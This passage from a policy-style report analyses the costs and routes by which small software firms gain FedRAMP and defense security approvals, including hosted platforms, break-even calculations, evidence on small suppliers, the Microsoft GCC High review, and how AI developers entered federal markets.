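Onebrief, which makes military planning software, took the first of these options, hosting. Onebrief (2026) announced in July that it had reached Class D through Game Warden and that agencies could find it in the Marketplace under Game Warden's authorization. Without a host, a company still needs a sponsor to reach Class D, and Carbone reports that FedRAMP has postponed its pilot of a direct route until January 2027. Hosting therefore lets a newcomer reach a level it could not yet reach alone.

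The published prices for selling through an approved company are high for a small firm. *Game Warden* is listed on AWS Marketplace at $500,000 for a 12-month license plus a one-time $50,000 installation fee, and Amazon's infrastructure charges may be extra. Knox charges from about $500,000 per application, but its guide gives no period for that price, so a buyer would need to ask whether it recurs.

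Palantir's FedStart works similarly but requires customers to package their software in containers, standard bundles that run the same way on any compatible system. Knox Systems' *Best FedHIVE Alternatives for FedRAMP Authorization in 2026* (2026), a comparison of rival hosts, quotes Palantir as claiming that most partners get authorized within four months. The $1 monthly price on AWS Marketplace's *Palantir FedStart* listing is a placeholder for one Palantir negotiates privately. A summary on the same page, labeled "AI Insights", describes fees that rise with usage. If that is right, FedStart may suit a company with few sales better than a flat license does. Large companies also use FedStart, and Palantir announced in April 2025 that Anthropic had joined.

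### What a host cannot supply

With a host, Larkfield may not need to find a sponsor, but it still has to find a customer. Knox advertises that its customers inherit "authorization coverage" across the agencies that already use its platform. But each agency must still sign its own authorization to operate, and it may not yet trust Larkfield's application even if it trusts Knox's servers.

Hosts also differ in how many agencies have authorized them. The FedRAMP listing for Game Warden shows four agency authorizations since its certification in August 2025. FedRAMP's *United States Air Force* page shows that one came from the Air Force, which is encouraging for Larkfield's aircraft plan but little help with the truck agency.

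The approval also stays with the platform. AWS said in 2023 that Game Warden's customers benefit from inherited compliance while their software runs there. Second Front promises that customers can move their software and data elsewhere. Larkfield could take its code but would lose the approval, and its federal customers might have to stop using the product until Larkfield obtained another.

This gives the host some power over the price at renewal. Knox Systems' earlier page, *How Much Can You Save on FedRAMP?*, quoted $350,000 for a service that Knox now prices from $500,000. The two packages may not be identical, but a hosted company should negotiate a cap on increases before it moves onto the host's platform. *Knox Systems And Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reported in October that the two companies had become partners, so a hosted company may also have fewer competing hosts to bargain with.

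Anitian, a company that sells tools for obtaining a separate approval, lists further dangers in a white paper on Microsoft's site, *Risks of Relying on Third-Party Hosted Platform as a Service (PaaS)*. The host could lose its authorization because of a design flaw in the platform, and every hosted application would then lose its authorization too. An outage would also affect all of them at once. Anitian has a commercial interest in these warnings, and a 20-person firm running its own secure environment might well have more failures than a specialist. But if Larkfield ran its own environment, it could fix failures itself instead of waiting for the host.

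Game Warden's certification is also Rev5, which FedRAMP has promised to keep active only until the end of 2028. A company that starts selling through Game Warden now and expects five years of sales is relying on Second Front to complete the change to 20x.

### Selling through a cloud provider or a reseller

If Larkfield rents computing from a large certified cloud, the cloud's certification covers the servers that run Larkfield's software but not the software itself. Wolters Kluwer (2026) makes this distinction in describing its audit product, TeamMate, for which assessors examined both the infrastructure and the application. A cloud provider can also include another company's product in its own certified service, as some have done with AI models, but the provider decides which products are worth the work.

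A marketplace or reseller mostly makes software easier to buy. The reseller Carahsoft, for instance, holds contracts that let agencies order software without negotiating separately with each small supplier. Second Front sells Game Warden through these contracts. An agency could buy Larkfield's software this way and still be unable to use it, because the contract doesn't authorize the software to hold federal data.

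The Game Warden listing doesn't include Carahsoft's margin, and companies usually negotiate such terms privately. Larkfield should check whether any percentage applies to sales or to profit. If it makes $250,000 of profit on $1 million of sales, giving up a fifth of the profit costs $50,000, while giving up a fifth of the sales costs $200,000 and leaves Larkfield with $50,000.

### Working under a cleared prime contractor

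A prime contractor brings customers, contracts, secure premises and cleared staff. Its facility clearance doesn't cover Larkfield or Larkfield's engineers, but the prime could license the software, run it with its own cleared employees and describe any faults to Larkfield in unclassified terms. Larkfield then wouldn't need a secure room or have to wait for its engineers to be cleared. However, this arrangement would make the product harder to repair and let the prime control the relationship with the Air Force. If the work goes well, the prime could later sponsor Larkfield for a clearance.

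Dropzone AI, which makes AI agents that investigate security alerts, combines these routes. Dropzone AI (2026) announced in March that Leidos, a contractor with 47,000 employees, would invest in Dropzone and adapt its product for federal security teams. Leidos and Second Front were deploying the product on Game Warden. The reseller Carahsoft also lists it on its *AI SOC Agents for Government Security* page. All three companies presumably expect to be paid for their part: Second Front for supplying the approved environment, Leidos for its knowledge of the customers, and Carahsoft for handling the purchasing.

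The arrangement gives Dropzone access that would have taken it years to build, but it depends on a partner with its own plans. In September, Leidos launched UpHold Effect, an automated product for federal security teams. Leidos can now offer the same customers a product under its own name, whether or not that product uses Dropzone's agents.

### The yearly profit each route requires

The calculation at the start compared a single cost with the expected profit. This comparison also depends on upkeep and the timing of sales, because a license costs little at first but a lot every year, while a company's own Rev5 approval costs the most before it brings in any revenue.

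Let *F* be the upfront cost, *u* the yearly upkeep, *p* the chance of success and *M* the yearly profit from federal sales before the cost of approval. *A* is the number of sales years, with later years counting for less. An investor who wants a 15 percent return values a dollar due in one year at 87 cents today. If the discount rate is *r*, sales last five years and they begin after a delay of *d* years, then

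*A* = [1/(1 + *r*) + 1/(1 + *r*)² + … + 1/(1 + *r*)⁵] ÷ (1 + *r*)^*d*.

The company spends *F* at the start whether or not it succeeds. It pays upkeep only after approval. Its expected gain is therefore *p* × *A* × (*M* − *u*) − *F*, and it breaks even when

*M* = *u* + *F* ÷ (*p* × *A*).

A small firm might spend $1.5 million seeking a Rev5 approval and $500,000 a year keeping it. With a two-year delay and a 15 percent discount rate, *A* is 2.53. If the firm has an even chance of success, *F* ÷ (*p* × *A*) is about $1.18 million. The yearly cost of keeping the approval brings the profit it needs to $1.68 million a year, before approval costs are subtracted.

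| Route | *F* | *u* | Delay | *p* | Discount rate | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm, own Rev5 approval | $1.5m | $0.5m | 2 years | 0.9 | 8% | $0.99m |
| Small firm, own Rev5 approval | $1.5m | $0.5m | 2 years | 0.5 | 15% | $1.68m |
| Small firm, Game Warden | $0.2m | $0.5m | 1 year | 0.7 | 15% | $0.60m |
| Small firm, Game Warden, with a fifth of profit paid to a reseller | $0.2m | $0.5m | 1 year | 0.7 | 15% | $0.75m |
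| Small firm, own 20x certification | $0.25m | $0.25m | 1 year | 0.7 | 15% | $0.37m |

The Rev5 cost is close to the $1.55 million average in GAO's study, and the upkeep is consistent with the total of Knox's separate items. Two years is the low end of FedRAMP's late-2024 estimate. Game Warden's upkeep is its list price, and its upfront cost is the installation fee plus an assumed $150,000 for Larkfield's own work. For 20x, the upfront cost is near the middle of Platform28's range, and the upkeep would cover one of Agency Cybersecurity's engineers and an assessment at the bottom of Knox's range. The chances of success, discount rates, five years of sales, one-year delays and reseller's share are assumptions.

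At a profit margin of 25 percent, the small firm needs federal sales of about $6.7 million a year to justify its own Rev5 approval, $2.4 million for Game Warden and $1.5 million for 20x. Larkfield expects $1 million, so it would lose money on all three routes at that level of sales. The Game Warden license alone would cost twice Larkfield's expected profit.

Even with Knox's lowest upfront figure for Rev5, $730,000, the small firm needs $1.08 million a year, well above the figure for hosting. The advantage of 20x over hosting is less certain because it depends on upkeep costs that nobody has measured. If 20x cost as much to maintain as Rev5, the small firm would need $0.62 million a year, slightly more than with Game Warden.

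It also matters when the license begins. If Larkfield had to pay Second Front for a full year before its first sale, its upfront cost would rise to $700,000 and the profit it needed to $840,000. Second Front's *2F Game Warden* page advertises approval in as little as 90 days, but that speed saves much less if the first agency takes another nine months to sign.

The formula also assumes that a delay postpones sales without losing any. If the opportunity ends five years after the company starts, a two-year delay leaves only three years of sales. The small firm would then need $2.24 million a year to justify its own Rev5 approval, while the figure for Game Warden would barely change, at $0.62 million. OpsLab, a small software firm, expected a defense approval at Impact Level 5 to cost $1 million and take up to two years. According to an AWS customer story, it chose Game Warden mainly for speed,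 and its chief executive said the money was not the most important thing.

### How much of the handicap comes from sponsorship

For the same Rev5 approval, the small firm in the table needs about $700,000 more profit a year than the large one. The two face identical costs and delays, so the gap comes entirely from the small firm's lower chance of success and its more expensive capital. This table varies the small firm's chances and the delay, and keeps its discount rate at 15 percent:

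| Chance of success | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.53m | $1.68m | $1.86m |
| 0.7 | $1.24m | $1.35m | $1.47m |
| 0.9 | $1.07m | $1.16m | $1.26m |

With a two-year delay, raising the small firm's chances from 50 to 90 percent cuts the profit it needs by about $530,000, which closes three-quarters of the gap. Saving a year cuts the profit it needs by only about $155,000. If the lack of a sponsor fully explains the small firm's worse odds, it is also the main reason for the gap. But small firms also fail for other reasons, such as running out of money halfway through an assessment. If a guaranteed sponsor raised the odds only to 70 percent, it would close about half of the gap.

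These figures also assume that the firm spends the full $1.5 million before it learns whether it has a sponsor. If it instead spends $300,000 on preparation and the other $1.2 million only after finding a sponsor, it needs a profit of $1.26 million a year rather than $1.68 million. This assumes a 56 percent chance of finding a sponsor and a 90 percent chance of success after that, which keeps the overall chance at about half. Uncertainty about a sponsor then adds only about $105,000 a year to the profit the firm would need if it already had one.

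Newcomers are therefore at a disadvantage mostly because they must spend heavily before anyone has agreed to sponsor them. Agencies that wait for a nearly finished product are understandably cautious, but they make this problem worse. An early, conditional commitment from an agency would help a newcomer almost as much as removing the sponsor requirement.

FedRAMP's review time is no longer the main problem. Its typical Rev5 review took less than five weeks by July 2025, according to FedRAMP (2025), and the General Services Administration puts the average 20x review at about three weeks, only slightly faster. A small firm gains more from not needing a sponsor under 20x, because it no longer risks spending $1.5 million and then failing for lack of one.

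### Which route suits which firm

A company should normally apply for 20x itself if its software runs on a certified cloud and needs no more than Class C, and if it has engineers who can build the automated checks. A large vendor has even more reason to apply, because it can spread the cost of upkeep over many sales. Starting a Rev5 approval now makes sense only for a company with a committed sponsor and a nearly finished package, since Rev5 applications close in June 2027.

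Hosting suits a company that needs Class D or a defense approval soon and whose expected profit is well above the license fee. A company that runs its own servers and would have no other route after June could also use hosting, but it would have to move its product.

The route with the lowest break-even point isn't always the most profitable. A sponsored approval at the table's Rev5 costs may still be available for some defense work. Where it is, a large firm would do better to hold its own approval once its profit passed about $2.8 million a year, assuming the hosted route would cost it a fifth of that profit. The small firm would do better with the hosted route however much it expected to sell, because its worse odds of approval and longer wait would cost it more than the host and the reseller took.

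Working under a prime contractor is best for a company with one modest opportunity, especially a classified one. The company risks little of its own money. It should try to get the prime's promise of sponsorship in writing while the prime still needs the company's product.

Larkfield's truck software business is too small to justify a $500,000 license. Given a 70 percent chance of success and a one-year delay, its expected profit of $250,000 a year would support about $200,000 of upfront spending if upkeep stayed at $150,000. That might just pay for a cheap Class C certification, with no margin for error. If its private customers already require a SOC 2 report, Larkfield should start with Class A and commit to the higher class when the truck agency is ready to buy.

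## Evidence on who is kept out and how much security is gained

A careful 20-person company like Larkfield can reasonably decide that approval isn't worth the cost. If many small firms decide the same, there are probably few of them among approved suppliers.

### Small firms among approved suppliers

Small firms are common among cleared contractors. They made up 65 percent of 12,000 cleared facilities, according to *Roadmap To Getting a Facility Clearance (FCL)*, a summary of a June 2020 DCSA webinar for small businesses by SENEDIA, a New England defense industry group. DCSA (2025) counted about 13,000 facilities in fiscal year 2024. Roughly 8,450 of these would belong to small firms if their share had held, but the 65 percent figure is more than six years old.

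Small businesses' share of cleared facilities should also be compared with their share of all companies that work with the Defense Department. That share was 73 percent in fiscal year 2021, according to a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing who cited the department's figures. Taken at face value, the two shares imply that a small supplier was about 30 percent less likely than a large one to hold a clearance. But DCSA counts facilities, and a large contractor may have several. If large contractors averaged two cleared facilities and small ones had one each, small firms would make up 79 percent of cleared companies, more than their share of all suppliers.

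Small firms probably manage this partly because a company can be cleared without storing classified information. GAO reported in its 2026 audit that about 8,000 of more than 12,500 cleared facilities do their classified work at other sites.

The evidence on cloud services is thinner. FedRAMP (2018) reported that over 30 percent of its providers were small businesses, but it counted companies with up to $35.5 million in sales as small. A firm near that limit can spread the cost of approval over far more revenue than Larkfield can. FedRAMP also interviewed more than 40 small providers, who said that approval took proportionally more of their resources, though small teams could make decisions faster. All of them had finished the process or were still in it, so the interviews left out firms that had given up or never applied.

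Small firms are also winning more cloud business. *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026), by Deltek, a company that tracks government contracts, found that identifiable federal cloud spending with small businesses rose from $3.8 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2025. Some of that money presumably went to small resellers of large companies' products, who would not need their own certification. Deltek also warns that software licenses tend to be short, so agencies can easily switch to a cheaper product. That is a serious risk for a firm that needs several years of sales to recover the cost of approval.

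FedRAMP's output suggests that its slowness used to hold back many providers. It authorized 49 services in fiscal year 2024, according to FedScoop, and 144 the next year as it cleared its backlog. The security requirements had not eased enough to explain the increase. But most of the providers in the backlog already had sponsors, so the increase shows how long FedRAMP delayed them, not how many companies never found a sponsor.

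### Why the Pentagon has fewer suppliers

People who believe security rules drive out small firms often point to the shrinking number of defense suppliers. GAO's *Small Business Contracting* (2021) found that the number of small businesses receiving Defense Department contracts fell by 43 percent between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. But spending on small businesses reached $80.5 billion in 2020, its highest level of the decade when adjusted for inflation.

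Counts for the whole government show a similar decline, but the result depends on the starting year. Senator Ernst's office found that agencies had lost about half their small suppliers since the 2008 peak but had slightly more in 2023 than in 2003. GovConWire reported a count by the research company HigherGov that started in 2010.

| Small businesses counted | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
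| Defense Department (GAO) | 42,723 in 2011 | 24,296 in 2020 | −43% |
| Whole government (Senator Ernst's office) | 144,774 in 2008 | 74,716 in 2023 | −48% |
| Whole government (Senator Ernst's office) | 74,042 in 2003 | 74,716 in 2023 | +1% |
| Prime contractors, whole government (GovConWire) | 121,270 in 2010 | 58,681 in 2022 | −52% |

Defense officials, researchers and small business executives gave GAO several explanations. Some blamed security rules, including unpredictable clearance delays and the cost of CMMC. Others blamed the government's effort to buy common goods and services through fewer, larger contracts. If an agency replaces ten $1 million contracts with one $10 million contract, nine suppliers can disappear from the count without failing any security check. HigherGov named both causes, along with contracts open only to a limited set of companies.

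Security rules are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in small suppliers, which began in 2011. CMMC did not appear in contracts until November 2025, and contractors did not have to meet its underlying requirements until 2017. The facility clearance program dates from 1993, yet in the Ernst figures the number of small suppliers almost doubled between 2003 and 2008. That increase may only reflect agencies getting better at recording contracts.

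The number of larger companies in defense contracting also fell, by an average of 7.3 percent a year, compared with 6 percent for small ones. Fixed costs are hardest on small firms, so if security costs had driven the decline, small firms should have left faster. The number of small businesses new to defense contracting fell by 22 percent between 2016 and 2020, but their share of all small contractors fell only from 14.6 to 13.9 percent. A barrier that mainly kept out newcomers should have reduced that share more.

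Mergers also shrink the count, because a large contractor that buys a small one reduces it by one even if the military keeps using the same product. The decline also includes some firms that still do defense work, because GAO's count omits subcontractors. If Larkfield stopped selling directly to the Air Force and worked under a prime contractor to avoid clearance costs, it would look like a lost supplier. Security rules may push more small firms into subcontracting than out of defense work altogether, but nobody has measured this.

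### The Air Force's open competitions

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on bringing newcomers into defense work. It studies the Air Force's part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that pays small firms to develop technology. The Air Force had always asked for something specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

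Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked proposals won. Firms that narrowly won probably resembled those that narrowly lost, so the researchers could attribute later differences between them to the award itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award, and the researchers followed them until January 2023.

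| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No significant effect |
| Patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | Higher chance, but weak evidence |

The first effect is large, given that only about 17 percent of the firms in the sample won a later defense contract outside SBIR. Its exact size is uncertain, but the researchers are confident that open awards did better than conventional ones. Award size doesn't explain the difference, because open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional ones.

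Open competitions also drew younger companies with more venture capital, which might have done better anyway. But among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. The effect therefore doesn't depend on attracting a new kind of applicant.

The study provides little evidence about security rules, because the Air Force didn't vary them. No SBIR project is classified, and winners and losers faced the same clearance requirements when they sought other work. The results do show that the Air Force could bring in many more newcomers without relaxing any security rule. Part of the barrier was therefore the Air Force's habit of deciding in advance what it wanted to buy. If clearances also held back some winners, the benefit of an open award might have been greater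 without them, but the data are not enough to estimate how much greater.

The same method could measure the effect of sponsorship directly. The Defense Innovation Unit plans to award prototype contracts that come with sponsorship. If it ranked the applicants and accepted as many as it could afford, researchers could compare companies just above and below the cutoff to learn how much a guaranteed sponsor helps.

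### How Microsoft's government cloud won approval

Keeping out some firms could still be worthwhile if the reviews reliably stopped insecure products, but the most detailed public account of a FedRAMP review gives reason to doubt that they do. The nonprofit news organization ProPublica published that account in March 2026. It describes the review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, a version of its email and office software for highly sensitive government data. The reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

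The Justice Department authorized Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor had examined it. When the service reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said producing these for every service in the package was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail it wanted. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such material.

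Microsoft paid two outside firms in turn, Coalfire and Kratos, to assess its product. According to a former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos says that it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet and that Microsoft submitted every diagram the rules required. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which the firm disputed.

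In the summer of 2023, Chinese government hackers broke into a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had already authorized, and stole emails from senior officials, including the commerce secretary. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that it would support him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. That October he ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company.

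Microsoft objected, and its customer, the Justice Department, took its side. At a meeting in December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, criticized FedRAMP's work. Pete Waterman reopened the review soon after becoming FedRAMP's director in 2024. A new team stopped relying on the diagrams and looked at other evidence. It reviewed only two of the many services in the package, but found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

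FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. It imposed conditions and attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has since met FedRAMP's conditions. Its main representative in the talks, John Bergin, blamed FedRAMP for demanding diagrams without setting a standard for them. The company also says it never received the second team's criticisms. The General Services Administration did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had made significant reforms since 2020. It said the program's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, rather than to decide whether a service is secure enough. The Justice Department declined to respond. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says there was "absolutely no connection" between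 her hiring and the decisions on GCC High.

Some of the criticism comes from former reviewers who want to defend their own judgment, and ProPublica doesn't link any breach of GCC High to the missing diagrams. But the second team reached the same conclusion as the first by a different method. Microsoft also didn't mention in the security plan it gave the Justice Department that engineers in China helped maintain government systems. The department barred foreigners from such work, and a department employee said officials learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

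### Why refusal became too expensive

Agencies could use Microsoft's GCC High cloud service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. The Justice Department's authorization reassured other agencies, and defense contractors bought the service to meet the Pentagon's cloud security rules. By late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers were more worried about Microsoft's customers than about Microsoft. They noted in their summary that refusing to authorize the service would affect several agencies that already relied on it.

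Suppose an agency is choosing between two cloud services, and the safer one costs $1 million more but would save an expected $6 million in losses from hacking. The agency should choose the safer one. But if it has already moved its email and files to the less secure service, and leaving would cost another $10 million, switching would cost $11 million and save the same $6 million, so the agency would do better to stay. Officials can therefore reasonably approve a service that they would have rejected on the same evidence a few years earlier, before the agency depended on it.

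Some officials had personal reasons to favor approval. Without it, Rogers would have been answerable if hackers had broken into GCC High. The alternative also wasn't necessarily safe, since Justice officials thought the cloud was better than the old government data centers it replaced.

A vendor that can keep selling during a review also has less reason to hurry, although Bergin complained that the delay was hurting Microsoft's sales. Larkfield, a newcomer, could not have paid its staff through a five-year review, and FedRAMP could have turned it away without disrupting anybody. Both companies faced the same requirement on paper, but it was much easier to enforce against the one without customers.

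The reviewers found real problems. One told Justice officials that the team had uncovered an issue every time it managed to see inside part of Microsoft's system. Close technical review can therefore produce useful information, and the cover report passed some of it to agencies. But FedRAMP failed to act on the findings when it could still have refused authorization without much disruption.

### What inspections of cleared companies can measure

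DCSA inspects contractors after it clears them, and GAO's April 2026 audit has the fullest figures on the results. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews and recorded 815 violations, incidents in which a contractor broke the rules in a way that could expose classified information. Most were data spills, in which classified material ends up on an unclassified computer, and contractors usually reported them themselves. Contractors had resolved about 70 percent of the violations by September 2025.

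Another 1,032 vulnerabilities were still open in September. These are weaknesses in a company's security program that someone could exploit. Faulty procedures made up 22 percent, gaps in training and briefings 20 percent, and weaknesses in computer security 11 percent. More than three-quarters of all the open vulnerabilities had been open for 90 days or less.

There was about one violation for every 15 cleared facilities, which could mean that contractors are careless or that they are honest about small mistakes. The figures also depend on how much DCSA inspects. It completed only 49 security reviews in fiscal year 2021, during the pandemic, so finding few problems that year would not have meant that contractors had become safer.

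Measuring the benefit requires knowing what would have happened without the rules. Suppose 100 cleared companies suffer five serious leaks in a year. The rules prevented 45 leaks if the companies would otherwise have suffered 50, but only one if they would otherwise have suffered six. An auditor would count five leaks in both cases. A natural comparison group would be similar companies that handle secrets without being cleared, but the government doesn't allow that.

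The closest evidence to a comparison comes from DCSA officials, who told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. If that is right, regular inspections keep companies from becoming lax. But DCSA chooses which reviews to postpone, partly by risk, so the companies it inspects late may differ from those it inspects on time. If it tends to postpone the safer ones, the true effect of delay is even larger. The figure also counts vulnerabilities rather than stolen secrets. Because it covers only inspections after a company is cleared, it can't show whether the original vetting or the need for a sponsor improves security.

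The evidence on cloud security has a similar gap. GovRAMP, which runs a program like FedRAMP for state and local governments, followed 181 providers between January 2024 and September 2025. GovRAMP (2026) reported that their performance on security controls improved by 40 to 60 percent in the first year. But these companies had chosen to work on their security, and many would probably have fixed some of the problems without the program. Passing more checks is also only indirect evidence of fewer break-ins.

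The lack of good evidence has practical consequences. In 2023 DCSA said it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared companies properly, and it completed 3,618 reviews when the rules called for 9,611. It asked the Pentagon for hundreds more inspectors and specialists. By September 2025 the Pentagon had not acted on any of its proposals, and officials told GAO that one reason was a lack of data.

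### The case that the rules prevent serious losses

The best argument for the rules is that the worst losses are rare and enormous, so a successful program would leave few traces in annual statistics. Some of these losses are also permanent, because the government can't take back what a foreign military has learned about a weapon. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers stole data from several agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

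The rules may also deter companies that never appear in the figures. A firm secretly controlled by a hostile government has good reason not to apply for a clearance if it must disclose its owners and let investigators question its managers. DCSA knows about many of the 815 violations only because cleared companies must report them. Without that requirement, the count might be close to zero while the leaks continued. Small cloud providers told FedRAMP in 2018 that authorization had improved security across all their products, including those they sold to private customers.

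Preventing even a few disasters could justify the expense. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in fiscal year 2025. Assuming each of 12,500 cleared facilities also spent $50,000 a year on compliance, the total would be about $788 million a year. The Air Force's new drone aircraft program is worth $6 billion, according to Howell and colleagues. If theft by spies could destroy half the value of a program like that, the rules would pay for themselves by preventing one such theft about every 3.8 years.

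That seems plausible given how often foreign governments try. But the calculation compares all the rules with no rules, and nobody proposes giving secrets to unvetted companies. The argument is strong for checking who controls a company, requiring it to report leaks and inspecting it regularly, because each could stop or expose a spy. It is much weaker for requiring a sponsor before vetting can begin, which mainly saves DCSA time.

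DCSA could get better evidence at little extra cost. In fiscal year 2026 it planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of companies that keep no classified material on site, out of several thousand such companies. It could choose by lottery among companies of similar risk, review the rest a year later, and compare how many problems each group had. The difference would show how much a timely review achieves, and every company would still be reviewed eventually.

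## How AI developers have entered federal and classified markets

Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied AI models to federal agencies before either had its own FedRAMP approval. They put their models inside systems that the government had already approved. Larkfield could do the same by paying a host. OpenAI has since earned its own certification, with official help that FedRAMP did not offer to companies like Larkfield.

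### Selling a model inside an approved cloud

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a model is only one component of a service. Anthropic tells government customers of its Claude models that they rely on the approval of whatever platform runs Claude. Amazon and Google offer Claude in their government clouds.

In June 2025, Anthropic announced that agencies could use Claude in Amazon's government cloud for data up to FedRAMP's high level and the Defense Department's Impact Level 5. The first two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, had already been on sale to private customers for about a year or more. Without their own approval, Anthropic and OpenAI typically had to work through established providers such as Microsoft and Google, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*.

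Google develops models and also owns an approved cloud. Google Cloud's existing Rev5 certification at the high level covers Gemini for Government, according to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*. Google could therefore add an AI product to a package that reviewers already knew.

Anthropic also sells a separate product, Claude for Government, which it says is authorized at FedRAMP's high level. But FedRAMP lists Anthropic's own 20x application as not yet certified. Both can be true if Claude for Government runs on a certified host. The most likely host is Palantir's FedStart, which Anthropic joined in April 2025, though Anthropic's guidance doesn't name the certification it relies on.

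### FedRAMP's priority for AI services

OpenAI also had trouble with sponsorship. It asked USAID, the foreign aid agency that was its first enterprise customer, for help with FedRAMP, but the Trump administration closed most of USAID in early 2025.

FedRAMP had tried once before to give AI services priority. In 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA) planned to let up to 12 AI services start the normal process earlier. It weighted the selection toward providers that agencies already wanted (GSA, 2024). FedRAMP withdrew the plan in January 2025 after a presidential order rescinded earlier policies.

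A new version took effect on August 18, 2025. It covered conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. Under the criteria from FedRAMP (2025), a provider had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and control over what each user can do
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from it inside the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise
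- show demand from at least five of the 24 largest agencies, or have a recommendation from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior federal technology officials
- sell through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts that any agency can order from
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

A provider that qualified for priority didn't need a sponsor. FedRAMP also gave it extra help before it applied and helped encourage agencies to adopt its product after approval. Other companies could also enter the first 20x pilot without a sponsor, but they faced a deadline of August 19, the day after the priority rules took effect, while priority services had no deadline.

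ChatGPT joined the priority list on September 2. By November 19, Perplexity had become the second service to qualify. Google's Gemini was probably the third, because FedRAMP planned to assess three AI services itself in January 2026 and certified Gemini that month.

The demand condition favored well-known firms. An ordinary applicant needed one agency to sponsor it, while a priority applicant needed interest from five large agencies. Expressing interest in a product takes an agency much less work than reviewing it, so the priority test was easier for OpenAI. Larkfield has interest from only one truck agency and would have failed that test. Its software would have been ineligible anyway, because it predicts repairs and isn't a conversational AI service.

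The alternative, a recommendation from the CIO Council, probably didn't help unknown firms much. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said the council was listing the technology that agencies wanted most. He promised that if a product was in high demand and met the criteria, "we will make sure it gets the attention it deserves" (Federal News Network, *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*, 2025). ChatGPT had both the recommendation and the agency demand.

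FedRAMP had a reasonable case for prioritizing services that many agencies would use, since that does more good if it can review only a few. But federal workers are more likely to ask for a chatbot they already use at home, which gives a company with a popular consumer product an advantage over one with a better product that nobody in government has tried. Perplexity qualified despite being smaller than Google, but it also had a popular public product, so its success is weak evidence that an unknown company could have done the same.

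### Certifications in late 2026

The table shows each company's position in FedRAMP's public listings in November 2026.

| Service | FedRAMP status | Date of first certification | Agency authorizations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot, Class C | January 9, 2026 | 1 |
| Google's Gemini for Government | 20x pilot, Class B, plus Google Cloud's Rev5 certification at the high level | January 21, 2026 (20x) | 2 |
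| Perplexity's Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x, Class C | February 1, 2026 (pilot) | 3 |
| Anthropic's 20x application | Not yet certified, class not shown | None | 0 |

The first certification dates may not be exact, because Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) still described all three companies on February 19 as awaiting approval. The authorization counts are a poor guide to how widely agencies use each service, because FedRAMP has stopped publishing reuse figures.

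If the January date is right, FedRAMP certified ChatGPT 129 days after giving it priority. OpenAI had planned to finish by early November, but the government shut down for six weeks that autumn. OpenAI first sought authorization at the low level, then announced in April 2026 that it had reached the moderate level, now called Class C. Agencies could then use OpenAI's most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, in the approved environment. By contrast, Claude's first users in Amazon's cloud had year-old models.

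OpenAI (2026) called its close collaboration with FedRAMP's team "essential to reaching this milestone". A company without priority may not get that much attention, particularly now that nearly 100 products are in process.

Perplexity moved faster. FedRAMP granted the company a pilot certification at least 74 days after prioritizing it, and full Class C certification on October 28, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The full certification came within nine weeks of applications opening, but Perplexity had by then been working with the program for at least 11 months, so a newcomer shouldn't expect to be certified as quickly.

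### Government-wide deals at token prices

On August 5, 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. Within days, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of access for $1. Later that month, Google offered a price of $0.47 per agency. In November, Perplexity offered 18 months for $0.25 and sold to agencies without a reseller, according to GSA (2025).

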